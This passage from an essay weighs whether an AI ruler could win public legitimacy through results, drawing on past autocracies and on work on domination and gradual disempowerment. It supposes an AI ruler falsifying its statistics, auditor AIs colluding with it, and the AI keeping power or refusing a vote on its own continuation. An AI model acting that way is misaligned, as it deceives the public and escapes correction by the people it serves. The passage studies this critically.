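People learn nothing about an AI ruler's performance from figures it could have falsified. Human rulers falsify figures too, but they need clerks to do it, and clerks can reveal the fraud. A country could reduce the problem by keeping its statistics office under human control, or by having other AI systems audit the ruler. Such audits only help if people have reason to trust the auditors and to believe they are not cooperating with the ruler.

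Rost applies six tests to a hypothetical superintelligent authority with limited powers and finds structural failures on four of them. He thinks better institutional design could fix two, which concern the limits of its powers and its resilience under stress. He sees no such fix for the other two. Citizens could not follow the reasons for its decisions, and they would be dominated in the philosopher Philip Pettit's sense, in which people are unfree if someone has an unchecked capacity to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it.

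This last argument is about whether the authority would have the right to rule, not whether people would believe that it did. Many people in history have accepted rulers with unchecked power over them. So domination is a serious reason not to build such an authority, but a poor predictor of whether the public would reject one. Rost's doubts about comprehension matter more for prediction, though they could point to acceptance as well as rejection, because people who can't detect a ruler's failures may go on accepting it.

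### Larger and steadier results

Defenders of rule by results could reply that all the evidence comes from governments whose results were mediocre by the standards of a very capable AI. South Korea's generals delivered growth of 10 per cent, but no population has yet had to decide whether to accept a ruler that also cured most cancers. An AI might also avoid the usual interruptions to good results, since it would not fall ill as Suharto did in December 1997, and it might foresee a debt crisis. If slumps bring down governments of this kind, an AI that avoided them might rule indefinitely.

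This is the best case for an AI authority that relies only on its results, and it can't be dismissed, because no government has ever offered results on that scale. But the argument deals with only half of Huntington's performance dilemma, because a successful ruler can still face a public that asks for a say, as in Seoul in 1987. An AI that governed brilliantly would still have to decide where to put a prison, how to divide an inheritance and whether to permit assisted dying. Each decision would leave some people worse off or opposed, and they could fairly ask what gives the system the right to decide. Economic growth can fund compensation for people who lose money, but compensation doesn't address the objections of people who think the decision was wrong.

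People born after the cures would also regard them as normal, much as young Mexican voters had no memory of the ruling party's best years. If the authority had promised steadiness, its first serious failure would be more shocking, particularly if people forgive machines less than they forgive humans, as the betting experiments suggest.

Even so, the public's demand for a say might not have the same force. In Park's model, a ruler who wants growth has to educate people who may then protest. If machines did most of the work, the ruler could have growth without an educated workforce.

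### A state that does not need its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because they need them to pay taxes, run offices and fight. People can stop doing these things by striking, emigrating or refusing orders, and that possibility gives rulers a reason to listen even between elections. If AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers one by one, each replacement may look sensible, but together they remove that reason, even if no AI seizes power.

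Oil states give a partial preview of a government that depends little on its people. A government that lives on oil money collects little tax and needs few of its people's skills, and several such governments in the Persian Gulf have held on to power without competitive elections. They still spend heavily on public jobs and subsidies, so they evidently think public acceptance is worth buying. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that the order of events matters a great deal, and that a country that already has working institutions when its citizens' labour loses value may keep them. But oil rulers still need human guards, and Norway still needs human workers, so neither example shows what would happen under a government that needed no human labour.

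Kulveit and his co-authors change the question about legitimacy. The governments discussed earlier wanted acceptance because lacking it was dangerous. Weyland asks whether an autocracy could survive with the firm support of its staff alone, and a fully automated state might not need even that. It could lack legitimacy and face no consequences. The public could then find an AI authority lacking in ways that have no bearing on whether it lasts.

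### How far human regimes are a guide

What the cases show about the governed would probably hold under an AI authority, because the people would still be human. Even in prosperous years, people got angry about beatings, rigged procedures and decisions made without them, and there is no obvious reason a new kind of ruler would change that. The European experiment suggests an AI ruler might make matters worse.

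The cases' lessons about rulers apply much less to an AI authority. Unlike a human autocrat, an AI system has no fortune or family to protect, and whether it would try to keep power depends on how its developers trained it and on what the people behind it want. It also needs fewer people to do its work, whereas most comparisons of regimes are based on rulers who rely on generals who can be tempted and police who must be paid.

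An AI authority without fear for itself could allow free newspapers, free assembly and open opposition while it governed. That might make it possible to test whether results suffice without soft repression, the key ingredient in Gerschewski's stable combinations. No comparison of autocracies could test this. If the people of Seoul and Hong Kong are any guide, the authority's critics would use this openness to demand a vote on whether it should continue. If it refused, it would have to start restricting those freedoms. By holding the vote, it would be asking for a mandate, which it would gain if it won.
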